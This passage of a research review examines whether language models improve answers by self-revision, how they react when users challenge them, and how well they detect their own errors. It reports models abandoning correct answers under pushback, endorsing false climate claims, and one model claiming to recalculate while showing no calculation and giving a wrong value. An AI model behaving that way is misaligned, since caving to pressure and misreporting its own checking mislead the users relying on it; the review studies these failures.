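Neither rating reliably predicts how much a single task will gain. Zebra puzzles gained the most but scored only 36 out of 100 for verifiability, and a task about geometric shapes scored 90 for reasoning but lost 2.1 points. The ratings are also the judgements of two language models. The pattern was weaker for individual models, and verifiability was a significant predictor for only three of the five.

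The study also doesn't cover long-form writing, summarisation or programming. It compares two or three calls with one, but doesn't test whether a vote among several answers would have used the extra computation better. On SAT, only the second prompt asks for a clause-by-clause check, and a first prompt that did the same might have produced some of the gain. SAT is also the clearest success for unaided revision, but nobody needs to rely on revision there because a short program can check an answer perfectly with almost no computation.

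### What happened when researchers removed the correct labels

Most of the early optimism came from experiments in which the model revised only its wrong answers. In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated such experiments with and without the correct labels, for up to two rounds of revision. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with correct labels | Revised, without labels |
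|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSense QA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSense QA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in accuracy turned into a loss. A strong model has little room to improve. GPT-4 first got 191 of 200 maths problems right, leaving only nine errors to fix. After two rounds it had 178 right, so it had changed at least 13 correct answers to wrong ones.

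The loaded "find problems" prompt caused much of GPT-3.5's collapse in accuracy on CommonSense QA, but the test's answer options also contributed. Huang and colleagues note that the wrong options often seem somewhat relevant to the question, so a model prompted to find problems can easily switch to one of them.

They also offered a general explanation. If the first prompt is good, the first answer is already the best the model can give, and a further prompt that adds no information can only move the model away from that answer. This explanation fits commonsense questions well but not SAT, where checking the clauses gives the model a result it didn't have when it chose its answer.

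Kamoi and colleagues then surveyed the field and argued that researchers were mixing up three questions: whether a model can improve its best first answers unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answers beat those from other methods. A fair test of the first question must meet these conditions:

- No part of the procedure uses the correct answers.
- The prompt for the first answer is as good as the researchers can make it.
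- The same model answers and revises, with the same information each time.

To show that self-correction beats other methods, a study must also compare it with strong alternatives, such as voting. By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that self-correction works on general tasks through prompting alone. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and uses training instead.

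Kamoi and colleagues made an exception for tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as the Game of 24, in which the player combines four given numbers to make 24. SAT answers are also easy to check, so their survey would have led us to expect the large SAT gains in 2026.

Liu and colleagues replied to Huang and colleagues in 2024 that models do have the ability, and that loaded prompts and a non-zero temperature had hidden it. Temperature controls how much randomness the software uses in choosing tokens. At zero it always takes the most probable one. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would approve its own answer with probability α. At temperature T the probability becomes

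P(approve) = α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

A model that rejects its answer 30% of the time at temperature 1 (α = 0.7) rejects it about 16% of the time at 0.5 and never at zero. Liu and colleagues argue that these random rejections lower accuracy. In their experiments, the effect of revision on GPT-3.5's accuracy got worse as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 was barely affected. They attribute the difference to GPT-4's tendency to reason before giving its verdict.

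This argument holds only if the model's preference is usually correct. If the model leans towards approving a wrong answer, a temperature of zero makes it approve that answer every time. Temperature also can't explain all of the earlier losses, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 at zero and both lost accuracy.

Even at temperature zero, neutral prompts raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. On CommonSense QA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one more correct answer out of 1,221. Gains this small are a weak reason to use a second pass routinely.

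### Larger comparisons

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The researchers concluded that correction helps overall, especially on hard questions. The table shows the average change across models, in percentage points, for four methods that don't use outside tools. RCI is the critique-and-improve method whose prompts Huang and colleagues used on maths and commonsense questions.

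| Method | GPQA (science) | AQUA (algebra) | GSM8K (school maths) | CommonSense QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | +22.1 | +8.2 | +5.3 | +1.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +18.9 | +9.9 | +5.8 | −1.4 |
| RCI | +1.4 | +5.9 | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Reflexion, without tools | +0.7 | −12.9 | −18.8 | −16.1 |

The method matters as much as the task. Tie and colleagues also measured fix and break rates for Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using right and wrong answers collected from several models. The fix rate was 31.6% on GPQA and 52.1% on HotpotQA, and the break rates were 8.1% and 6.7%. Both rates were better on HotpotQA, but Claude's first-pass accuracy was already 88% there, compared with 32% on GPQA. If these rates hold for Claude's own answers, the formula gives a gain of about 19 points on GPQA and only 0.2 on HotpotQA.

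The GPQA results need some caution, however, because the average first-pass score was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's normal four-option questions. The models could probably have done much better on their first answers. On GSM8K, telling the models to reason step by step in a single pass raised accuracy by 5.5 points, about as much as Self-Refine or Chain-of-Verification. Revision might have added little in a study that began with that prompt.

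*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is a broader test of 29 open-weight models on three tasks, covering 82 model-task combinations. Revision lowered accuracy in nearly half of them: 20 of 28 on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (questions about what stated correlations imply about causes). Some changes were large. On Corr2Cause, one programming model rose from 56% to 84% and another fell from 82% to 40%.

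Revising only the doubtful answers can make revision more likely to raise accuracy, because the formula then applies to answers with lower first-pass accuracy. Zhang trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% at first, 72.3% when the model revised everything, and 86.0% with the classifier. But on Corr2Cause, where revision had gained the programming model 28 points, the classifier blocked the revisions and the whole gain was lost. Such a filter is useful only if something in the first answer indicates that it is wrong.

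The effect of a second pass also varies with difficulty within a single subject. On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, a second pass improved 233 answers and worsened 342 across five models without extended reasoning. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. About 70% of the worsened answers came from critiques of problems that didn't exist.

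### TruthfulQA and HotpotQA

In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) found that self-reflection had opposite effects on accuracy in two tests, using the same model and procedure. They had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to each question, criticise each one separately, and then write a final answer based on all the answers and critiques. This avoided repeated requests to revise, which can imply that the previous answer was wrong.

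On TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer with a common misconception, reflection raised the answers' similarity to the reference answers from 66.8 to 72.8. It lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.2% on HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine several facts. When the researchers left out the critiques but kept the four answers, similarity on TruthfulQA was 60.7 and accuracy on HotpotQA was 80.8%, so the critiques were responsible for both the gain and the loss.

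To find the cause, Li and colleagues sorted the HotpotQA questions by difficulty and by how many of the candidate answers were right. Reflection generally helped when most candidates were wrong and hurt when most were right. In a follow-up with ten candidates, some of them deliberately wrong, reflection stopped helping once the share of correct candidates reached about 20% on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. Without critiques, the model tended to choose the majority answer among its candidates. It did so less often with critiques, which lowers accuracy when the majority is right.

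They suggest that results on TruthfulQA improved because the first answers were less often right and the questions were perhaps harder. This is plausible, but they could not test it directly because TruthfulQA answers are hard to mark as simply right or wrong.

The scoring method also affects the size of the measured loss. On HotpotQA, exact-match accuracy fell by 13.5 points, more than three times the fall Li and colleagues found when they marked answers by hand. Many revised answers were evidently still correct but worded differently. Huang and colleagues used exact matching on HotpotQA, so their figures may overstate the harm.

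### When a fix is only a change of format

Scoring problems can also create apparent gains in accuracy. A program usually marks an answer by searching for it in the model's text. If the model reaches its length limit before stating an answer, or states it in the wrong format, the program marks it wrong. A second pass that only states the answer properly then counts as a fix, although the model has corrected nothing.

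*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated changes in whether an answer was readable from real changes of answer. It mainly tested models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. In the 12 combinations of model and task where an appreciable share of first answers was unreadable, changes in readability accounted for more of the change in accuracy than changes between readable answers did. Prompts and length limits could reverse the result. Revision seemed harmful in one set-up, where the revised answers often hit the length limit, and helpful in another, where most of the formatting failures were in the first answers.

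To test this explanation, the researchers took the reasoning each model had already written and forced the model to end it with a readable answer. This removed a median of 71% of the effect they had attributed to readability. With formatting set aside, models with at least 4 billion parameters rarely changed their answers, while those with 0.8 and 2 billion changed theirs more often, and frequently for the worse.

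Some of the largest gains in other studies start from suspiciously low first scores. In Zhang's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but Tie and colleagues measured 81.6% for the same model on its first pass. Liu and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but the 3-billion-parameter version scored 85.2% on its first pass, and a larger model from the same family would normally do better. In both cases, revision may have made up for a poor first prompt or an unreadable answer. Chen and colleagues offer no direct evidence about the SAT results, and Stav and colleagues did not separate unreadable answers from wrong ones.

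### Which tasks gain, and whether the studies conflict

A second pass is most likely to improve accuracy on tasks where a check gives a definite result. Such a check keeps the break rate low, which matters most when the model is already accurate. SAT is the extreme case, followed by puzzles and arithmetic with explicit constraints. Multi-step reasoning tasks also tend to gain, since the model may find a slip by repeating the steps. Commonsense questions, sarcasm and recommendations offer little to check, and there is always a plausible alternative answer.

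A gain is also more likely when first-pass accuracy is low, because the model has few correct answers to lose. Even near-random switching can then raise its score, as on HLE. A gain on a hard test is therefore good evidence of self-correction only if the break rate is also low.

The positive and negative studies conflict much less when compared on similar tasks. On CommonSense QA, Huang and colleagues found losses, Liu and colleagues found almost no change with neutral prompts, and the best unaided method in CorrectBench gained about one point. None of these results suggests a substantial benefit. The large SAT gains come from a type of task that Huang and colleagues did not test.

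HotpotQA is harder to reconcile, because studies of the same test disagree even about the direction of the effect:

| Study | Model | Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Critique and revision, two rounds | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Neutral prompts, temperature zero | 31.0% | 47.0% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Four answers with critiques | 80.3% | 76.2% |
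| Tie and colleagues | Average of several models | Self-Refine | 80.8% | 85.5% |
| Tie and colleagues | Average of several models | RCI | 80.8% | 79.7% |

On HotpotQA, versions of GPT-3.5 scored from 26% to 80% before any revision, a far wider range than any effect of the second pass. The studies used different questions, prompts and scoring rules, and the first two used only 100 questions each. The effect of reflection is small enough that the choice of prompt and scoring can determine whether it appears to help or hurt, so the studies do not show which it does on this task.

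A developer can find out whether a second pass helps in a particular use by running both passes on a few hundred questions with known answers, then counting separately the wrong answers that were corrected and the right answers that became wrong. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5's second pass made more than a third of its right answers wrong, but the net change alone would have made the pass look harmless.

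## What happens when a user asks "Are you sure?"

Developers write prompts such as "Verify whether your answer is correct", but a chatbot user is more likely to type "Are you sure?" That also works as a reflection prompt, because the model rereads its answer and responds again. But the question is ambiguous, because the user may simply want a check, or may think the answer is wrong or dislike it.

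A model that treats "Are you sure?" as a request for a check will go through its working again and change its answer only if it finds a mistake. If it takes the question as a hint that the answer is wrong, it may apologise and give a different one without having found a mistake. Training can encourage the second response. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) cites research by Anthropic in which human raters and reward models sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

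Some deference is reasonable, since users may challenge wrong answers more often than right ones. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

odds of error after the challenge = odds of error before × P(challenge | wrong) / P(challenge | right)

A model that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so a challenged answer is probably wrong only if the user is more than nine times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one. A user who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer provides no evidence of error. Unless the question has only two possible answers, even a well-informed objection doesn't show which other answer is right. A challenge without a reason therefore justifies checking an answer, but usually not changing it.

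### Doubt and contradiction

The best-known early test is the FlipFlop experiment of 2023. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks. Those models are long out of date.

Saadat and Nemzer tested four newer language models on 200 maths and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a test set designed to have little overlap with training data. After each first answer, they separately tried three follow-ups: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence score from 1 to 100. In the rates below, calculated from their counts, "kept" is the share of right answers that stayed right, and "corrected" is the share of wrong answers that became right.

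| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": kept | "Are you sure?": corrected | "You are wrong!": kept | "You are wrong!": corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 99% | 23% | 92% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 46% | 9% | 77% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93% | 14% | 29% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 92% | 9% | 81% | 14% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 9 right answers after "Are you sure?" and 93 after "You are wrong!", but the number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 10 to 11. If the blunter message had made it check more carefully, it should have corrected more errors too. A milder challenge does not always make a model abandon fewer right answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 after "Are you sure?" and 30 after "You are wrong!".

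Saadat and Nemzer did not include a neutral request to answer again, so ordinary variation between attempts could explain small changes such as Claude's 9 losses and 10 corrections. It can't explain large changes such as GPT-5.2's fall from 133 right answers to 67, because a model that solved the questions afresh would score about the same on average.

Claude's stated confidence suggests that it had some information about which of its answers were right, but didn't use it when contradicted. In the third follow-up, a model's stated confidence was added to its score if its answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. Claude scored 7,876. It would have scored 6,200 by stating 100 every time, so it must have tended to be less confident about its wrong answers. It still gave up 71% of its right answers when contradicted. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13,795, but this mostly reflects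 how often it was right, since it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. Saadat and Nemzer read the score as good calibration.

### Climate facts under pressure

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how reliably chatbots explain climate change. According to *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026), the models answered established factual questions correctly 88 to 96% of the time, depending on the test, and climate scientists judged their longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work.

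*AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) describes the pushback test, in which researchers challenged 15 models on their correct answers. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally offered fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. According to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026), accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Since the researchers challenged only correct answers, the models must have abandoned about a third of them, or somewhat more.

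Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. This figure covers only the answers that changed, though some accounts of the report could suggest that it covers all answers. A model without a search tool can't easily tell fabricated evidence from real evidence, so it may be reasonable for it to give fabricated evidence some weight, but most of the changes came before the researchers had offered any.

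The design can only reveal losses in accuracy, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score even if it also left its errors uncorrected.

Longer conversations can expose weaknesses that a single challenge misses. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a Mistral model's answers did not shift after one turn of climate scepticism but did over five. Over the same five turns, a Llama model became less firm about established facts but firmer in correcting myths. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last reply, as a persistent user would.

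### Did the model check anything?

A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or giving in to the user. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separated the two in a study of eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback from the user, and counted only the difference as the effect of the pushback. This comparison matters because some models change their answers even without pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for about a quarter of its answers on the longest arithmetic problems.

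Six of the models also worked on arithmetic problems with known answers, and two of them behaved in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed fresh calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the civil challenges. About nine in ten of the replies with fresh calculations under those challenges ended with the right answer. The model gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, with a gap of 65 percentage points when the user expressed mild doubt.

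Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it switched in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, it had worked through 54 rounds of a calculation and answered the question correctly. After the pushback, it wrote that it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. A user might well trust that reply more because it mentions recalculating.

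Showing the working in its first answer can help a model stick to that answer. When Huang and Zhang planted a complete and correct derivation in Sonnet 4.6's first answer, pushback raised the rate at which the model abandoned the answer by 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the answer gave only the result. But a derivation with a planted error also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer under some challenges, and the benefit of correct working was unclear on a new set of problems.

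The study also used 240 short moral stories, measuring whether models changed their verdicts, not whether they were correct. A model's reaction to a user who stated the opposite view barely predicted its reaction to one who expressed mild doubt. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15. The two kinds of pushback therefore test different weaknesses, and a single sycophancy score can't rank models on both.

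Nine of the eleven models ran with extended reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. They might have checked their answers more often if they had reasoned more before replying.

### Disagreement from an expert

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) compared a neutral request to reconsider with plain disagreement. Five models answered 1,989 yes/no questions on medicine, science and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. The models then received either the neutral request or a message that another assistant, or an assistant specialised in the field, disagreed. The disagreement came from an AI, not the user, and included no reasons.

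For two small open-weight models, the researchers could measure how far each message shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". In Llama-3.1-8B, the neutral prompt multiplied the odds of the opposite answer by about 1.2 on average, anonymous disagreement by about 3 and expert disagreement by about 5, although the evidence was the same each time. In 63% of the cases where Llama reversed its answer after the expert's objection, it still gave its original answer the higher probability. The objection had made the opposite answer more likely, and random sampling then selected it.

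Expert disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Each model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but it started with so many right answers that its accuracy still fell.

The expert label had mixed effects. When an objection was attributed to an expert rather than left anonymous, the share of right answers that GPT-4o-mini gave up rose from 10.0% to 16.9%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's share fell from 12.6% to 10.2%. Adding an argument did more damage. In a separate test where the expert gave a two-sentence argument, GPT-4o-mini corrected 70% of its errors but also reversed 27.7% of its right answers. Because nearly 92% of its answers had been right, its accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

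### Models that hold firm

Some newer models keep their answers when challenged. Tang and Lin tested four newer models on 250 questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 reversed almost none of its answers. It was the only one whose accuracy did not fall under expert disagreement, while GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points and Grok-4.5 lost 4.8. In the study by Huang and Zhang, Claude Opus 5 did not change its moral verdicts under pressure, even on stories where its first answers had varied.

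Firmness is only valuable if the model can still correct itself. The moral stories have no answer key, so Opus 5's consistency there could be sound judgement or stubbornness. The LiveBench test gives better evidence on this point for Gemini 3 Pro, which kept 92% of its right answers when told it was wrong and corrected 11 of its 31 errors. These are small numbers from one kind of question, and some Gemini models changed their answers in other tests.

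### A good response, and how to test for it

If a user doubts that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a good reply keeps the answer and gives a reason the user can check, such as the fact that the federal parliament sits there. If the model does find a mistake, it should say what the mistake was, so the user can see that the answer didn't change just because they objected. If it can't settle the matter, as with a stranger's birthday, it should say so instead of replacing one guess with another. Sometimes the user objects because the answer was about mobile phones and the question was about landlines. In that case, the model should ask what seems wrong before defending or retracting its answer.

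When Tang and Lin told three models to revise an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change, the number of right answers the models turned into wrong ones fell from 171 to 76. The instruction helped less when the objector gave an argument, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's reversals towards a wrong answer only from 24.7% to 20.2%. The wording of the objection also matters. Adding that the expert "may be wrong" cut the same model's overall reversal rate from 7.8% to 1.4%, which suggests that users who want an honest check should say they are unsure.

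To test how well a model responds to a challenge, a researcher should challenge equal numbers of right and wrong answers and count the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because the flip rate alone doesn't show whether accuracy improved. Suppose three models each answer 200 yes/no questions, 100 of them correctly, and then change 50 answers when challenged, a flip rate of 25%. The first changes only right answers and ends with 50 correct. The second changes only wrong answers and ends with 150 correct. The third changes 25 of each and still has 100 correct.

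A test with equal numbers of initially right and wrong answers gives a good estimate of how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones, but the researcher should then apply those rates to the model's normal accuracy. A model that corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones gains 10 percentage points of accuracy on the balanced test, but loses 6 in ordinary use if 90% of its initial answers are right.

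The test also needs a version of each conversation without the challenge, to measure how often the model changes its answer anyway. The challenge should be worded in several ways, some expressing doubt and others contradicting the answer. Yes/no questions should be asked in opposite forms, because Huang and Zhang found that pressure often pushed models towards the word "no" itself, whether the question was "Was the action wrong?" or "Was the action acceptable?" If only one form is used, this tendency can be mistaken for a change of verdict.

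## How well models detect their own errors

Whether a model should change a challenged answer depends on whether it can detect that the answer is wrong. To correct the answer without help, it may also need to locate the fault and repair it. A model might detect that a total is impossible without finding the faulty step, or find the step but make the same mistake again.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

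In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested these abilities separately on three older models. Each model attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K maths problems, and Li then returned its wrong solutions in separate prompts. Li asked the model whether the solution was correct in one prompt, told it to check each step and correct any errors in another, and in a third also gave it the step where the model itself had located the error.

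| Model | Wrong solutions | Flagged as wrong | Repaired | Repaired, given the model's own location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 solutions but flagged only 15, so it must have repaired at least 28 that it had judged correct. It probably solved those problems from scratch while rewriting its answers, as Li also suggests. GPT-3.5, by contrast, flagged 137 solutions but left at least 92 of them wrong.

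Claude's low detection rate may be partly due to the detection prompt, which told the model to give its verdict before its explanation. The repair prompt, by contrast, had the model check each step first.

Locating errors is the least well tested of the three. Li did not compare the steps that the models named with an independent record of where the faults were, so we don't know how often the models were right. The hints lowered the repair rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude, perhaps because they directed the model to the wrong step. DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight, although Li describes the hints as harmful for all three models.

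This is a small single-author study, and some of its other conclusions are weakly supported. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%, and GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to do so. Li also argues that stronger models repair fewer of their errors because those errors are "deeper", meaning that they come from misreading the problem or from faulty logic rather than arithmetic slips. But the evidence for a lower repair rate is DeepSeek's five repairs out of 30, and the 95% confidence interval (6% to 35%) includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, and the paper gives two different starting accuracies each for GPT-3.5 and Claude. Still, the gap between flagging and repairing errors is too large for these problems to explain.

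*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten command-line agents caught about 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired about half of those they caught.

### Signals of a likely error

To notice an error, a model or its developer needs some signal that differs between right and wrong answers. There are four main candidates.

**The probability of the answer.** Researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities over the n tokens of the answer, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long:

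average log-probability = (1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | everything before wᵢ)

One way to detect errors is to score an answer by the probabilities the model assigned to its words. This requires no extra model calls, but many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. The score also depends on wording, since a rare word can lower it even when the answer is true.

**Stated confidence.** A developer or user can ask any chatbot how likely its answer is to be right. But the reply is also generated text, and training may have shaped it in ways that have little to do with accuracy.

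**Disagreement between samples.** Several different answers to the same question, like the three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, suggest that the model is guessing.

**Internal activations.** As a model reads and writes, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers and computes 5,376 numbers per token in each. Activations can hold information that does not appear in the text, but only someone running the model can record them.

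Researchers read the activations by training a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. They record the activations h for thousands of answers, label each answer (for example, by whether it was right), and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high for one label and low for the other. They then test the probe on answers left out of the fitting. If it predicts those labels well, the activations contain information about the label, although the model may not use it.

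AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well any of these signals separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 90 and 70, and two wrong ones with 80 and 60. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering all four by 50 points would change the model's calibration but not its AUROC.

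### A judgement already present after the answer

An answer's own probability may not expose an error. A model that always picks the most probable token has already favoured its answer at each step, so the same probabilities give it little reason to reject that answer afterwards. To detect an error, it needs a second evaluation that is at least partly independent of the first. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to human memory, where someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

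They looked for such an evaluation in Gemma 3 27B and in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller open-weight model, using short trivia questions. Each model first gave an answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then received the question and its answer again and replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, it gave a second answer. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling could not explain any change in the answer.

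Both models mostly approved their own answers. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it detected about 32% of its errors. Qwen accepted 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Accuracy improved somewhat between the first and second answers, from 75.5% to 79.2% for Gemma and from 58.5% to 63.2% for Qwen.

The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the activations at the line break just after the answer, whether the model would go on to say Y or N. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction to verify, which comes later. The table lists the probes' AUROC beside that of the signals visible from outside the model.

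| Model and answers | Stated confidence | Outside signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, all answers | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma, wrong answers only | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Qwen, all answers | 0.703 | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| Qwen, wrong answers only | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.917 |

For all answers, the probes did better than the combined signals, even though those signals included whether the answer was right, which a user would not know. So the model had largely formed its verdict before it was asked for one, and its stated confidence conveyed only part of that verdict. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the model gave it in an earlier prompt and on a scale with only ten levels. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers scored 0.564, barely better than chance, so the probes weren't just picking up on superficial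 features of the text.

Decoding a signal doesn't show that the model uses it, so Kumaran and colleagues also replaced Gemma's activations at the answer's tokens with averaged values. This almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Averaging out only the line break's activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information.

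### What the probe can and cannot reveal

The probe predicts the model's verdict on its own answer, and that verdict is often mistaken, so these results don't show that the model has a hidden lie detector. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so even a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would miss about two-thirds of its errors. Gemma's yes/no verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.65, compared with 0.74 for its stated confidence and 0.76 for the average log-probability of the answer.

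The second answers provide the stronger evidence for unexpressed information. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, but also 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Among the accepted ones, the outside signals barely predicted which it would change (0.556), while the probe method reached 0.867. The activations therefore contained some sign of doubt even when the model had output Y.

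Gemma's ability to repair errors was again largely separate from its ability to detect them. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not it had flagged the original. No outside signal predicted which changes would succeed. A probe trained to predict this scored 0.614 for Gemma and 0.679 for Qwen, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on for a single answer. The probe scored 0.862 on a task in which Gemma had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

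In principle, a developer could use such a probe to trigger revision only when it is likely to help. The probe would probably need retraining for each kind of task. A probe trained on the sentence task predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia well (0.934), but one trained on trivia did poorly on the sentence task (0.587).

The kind of wrong answer also affects how often a model rejects it. In a further test, Gemma judged four candidate answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions. It accepted the following shares of wrong answers:

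| Wrong answer shown | Accepted as correct |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible, written by GPT-4o | 31% |
| On the topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated to the question | 2% |

Gemma accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition, so it was not simply rejecting more answers regardless of whether they were right. More plausible errors are harder to notice, and a model's own errors are by definition plausible to that model.

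The gap between 59% and 31% could arise without favouritism, because Gemma's own errors come from questions it could not answer, whereas the invented answers appeared with every question, including the many it had answered correctly. A wrong answer is easy to reject when the model can produce the right one. *Verification Mirage* (2026) made a fairer comparison by using wrong answers from several models and adjusting for how easy each model's errors are to accept. All six models tested still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

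### Stated confidence in current models

Most users never see a model's activations, so its stated confidence matters more to them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave early evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. Measurements from 2026 show that the best current models are sometimes well calibrated, but a model that is well calibrated on one task can be far too confident on another.

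When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026). In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked it 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. Given only the relevant documents, it stated an average confidence of 98.5% but was right 82.9% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy. When it stated 90% or more, it averaged 94.5% and was right 94.8% of the time, though these figures were 93.5% and 88.9% when irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence. The marking program rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably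 smaller.

The largest gap between predicted and actual success was in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each before attempting them. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it expected to settle about 54, an average probability of 61.7%. It settled nine (10.3%), a remarkable mathematical result, though far fewer than it predicted. Letting the model pick the problems probably widened the gap, because the list would favour problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

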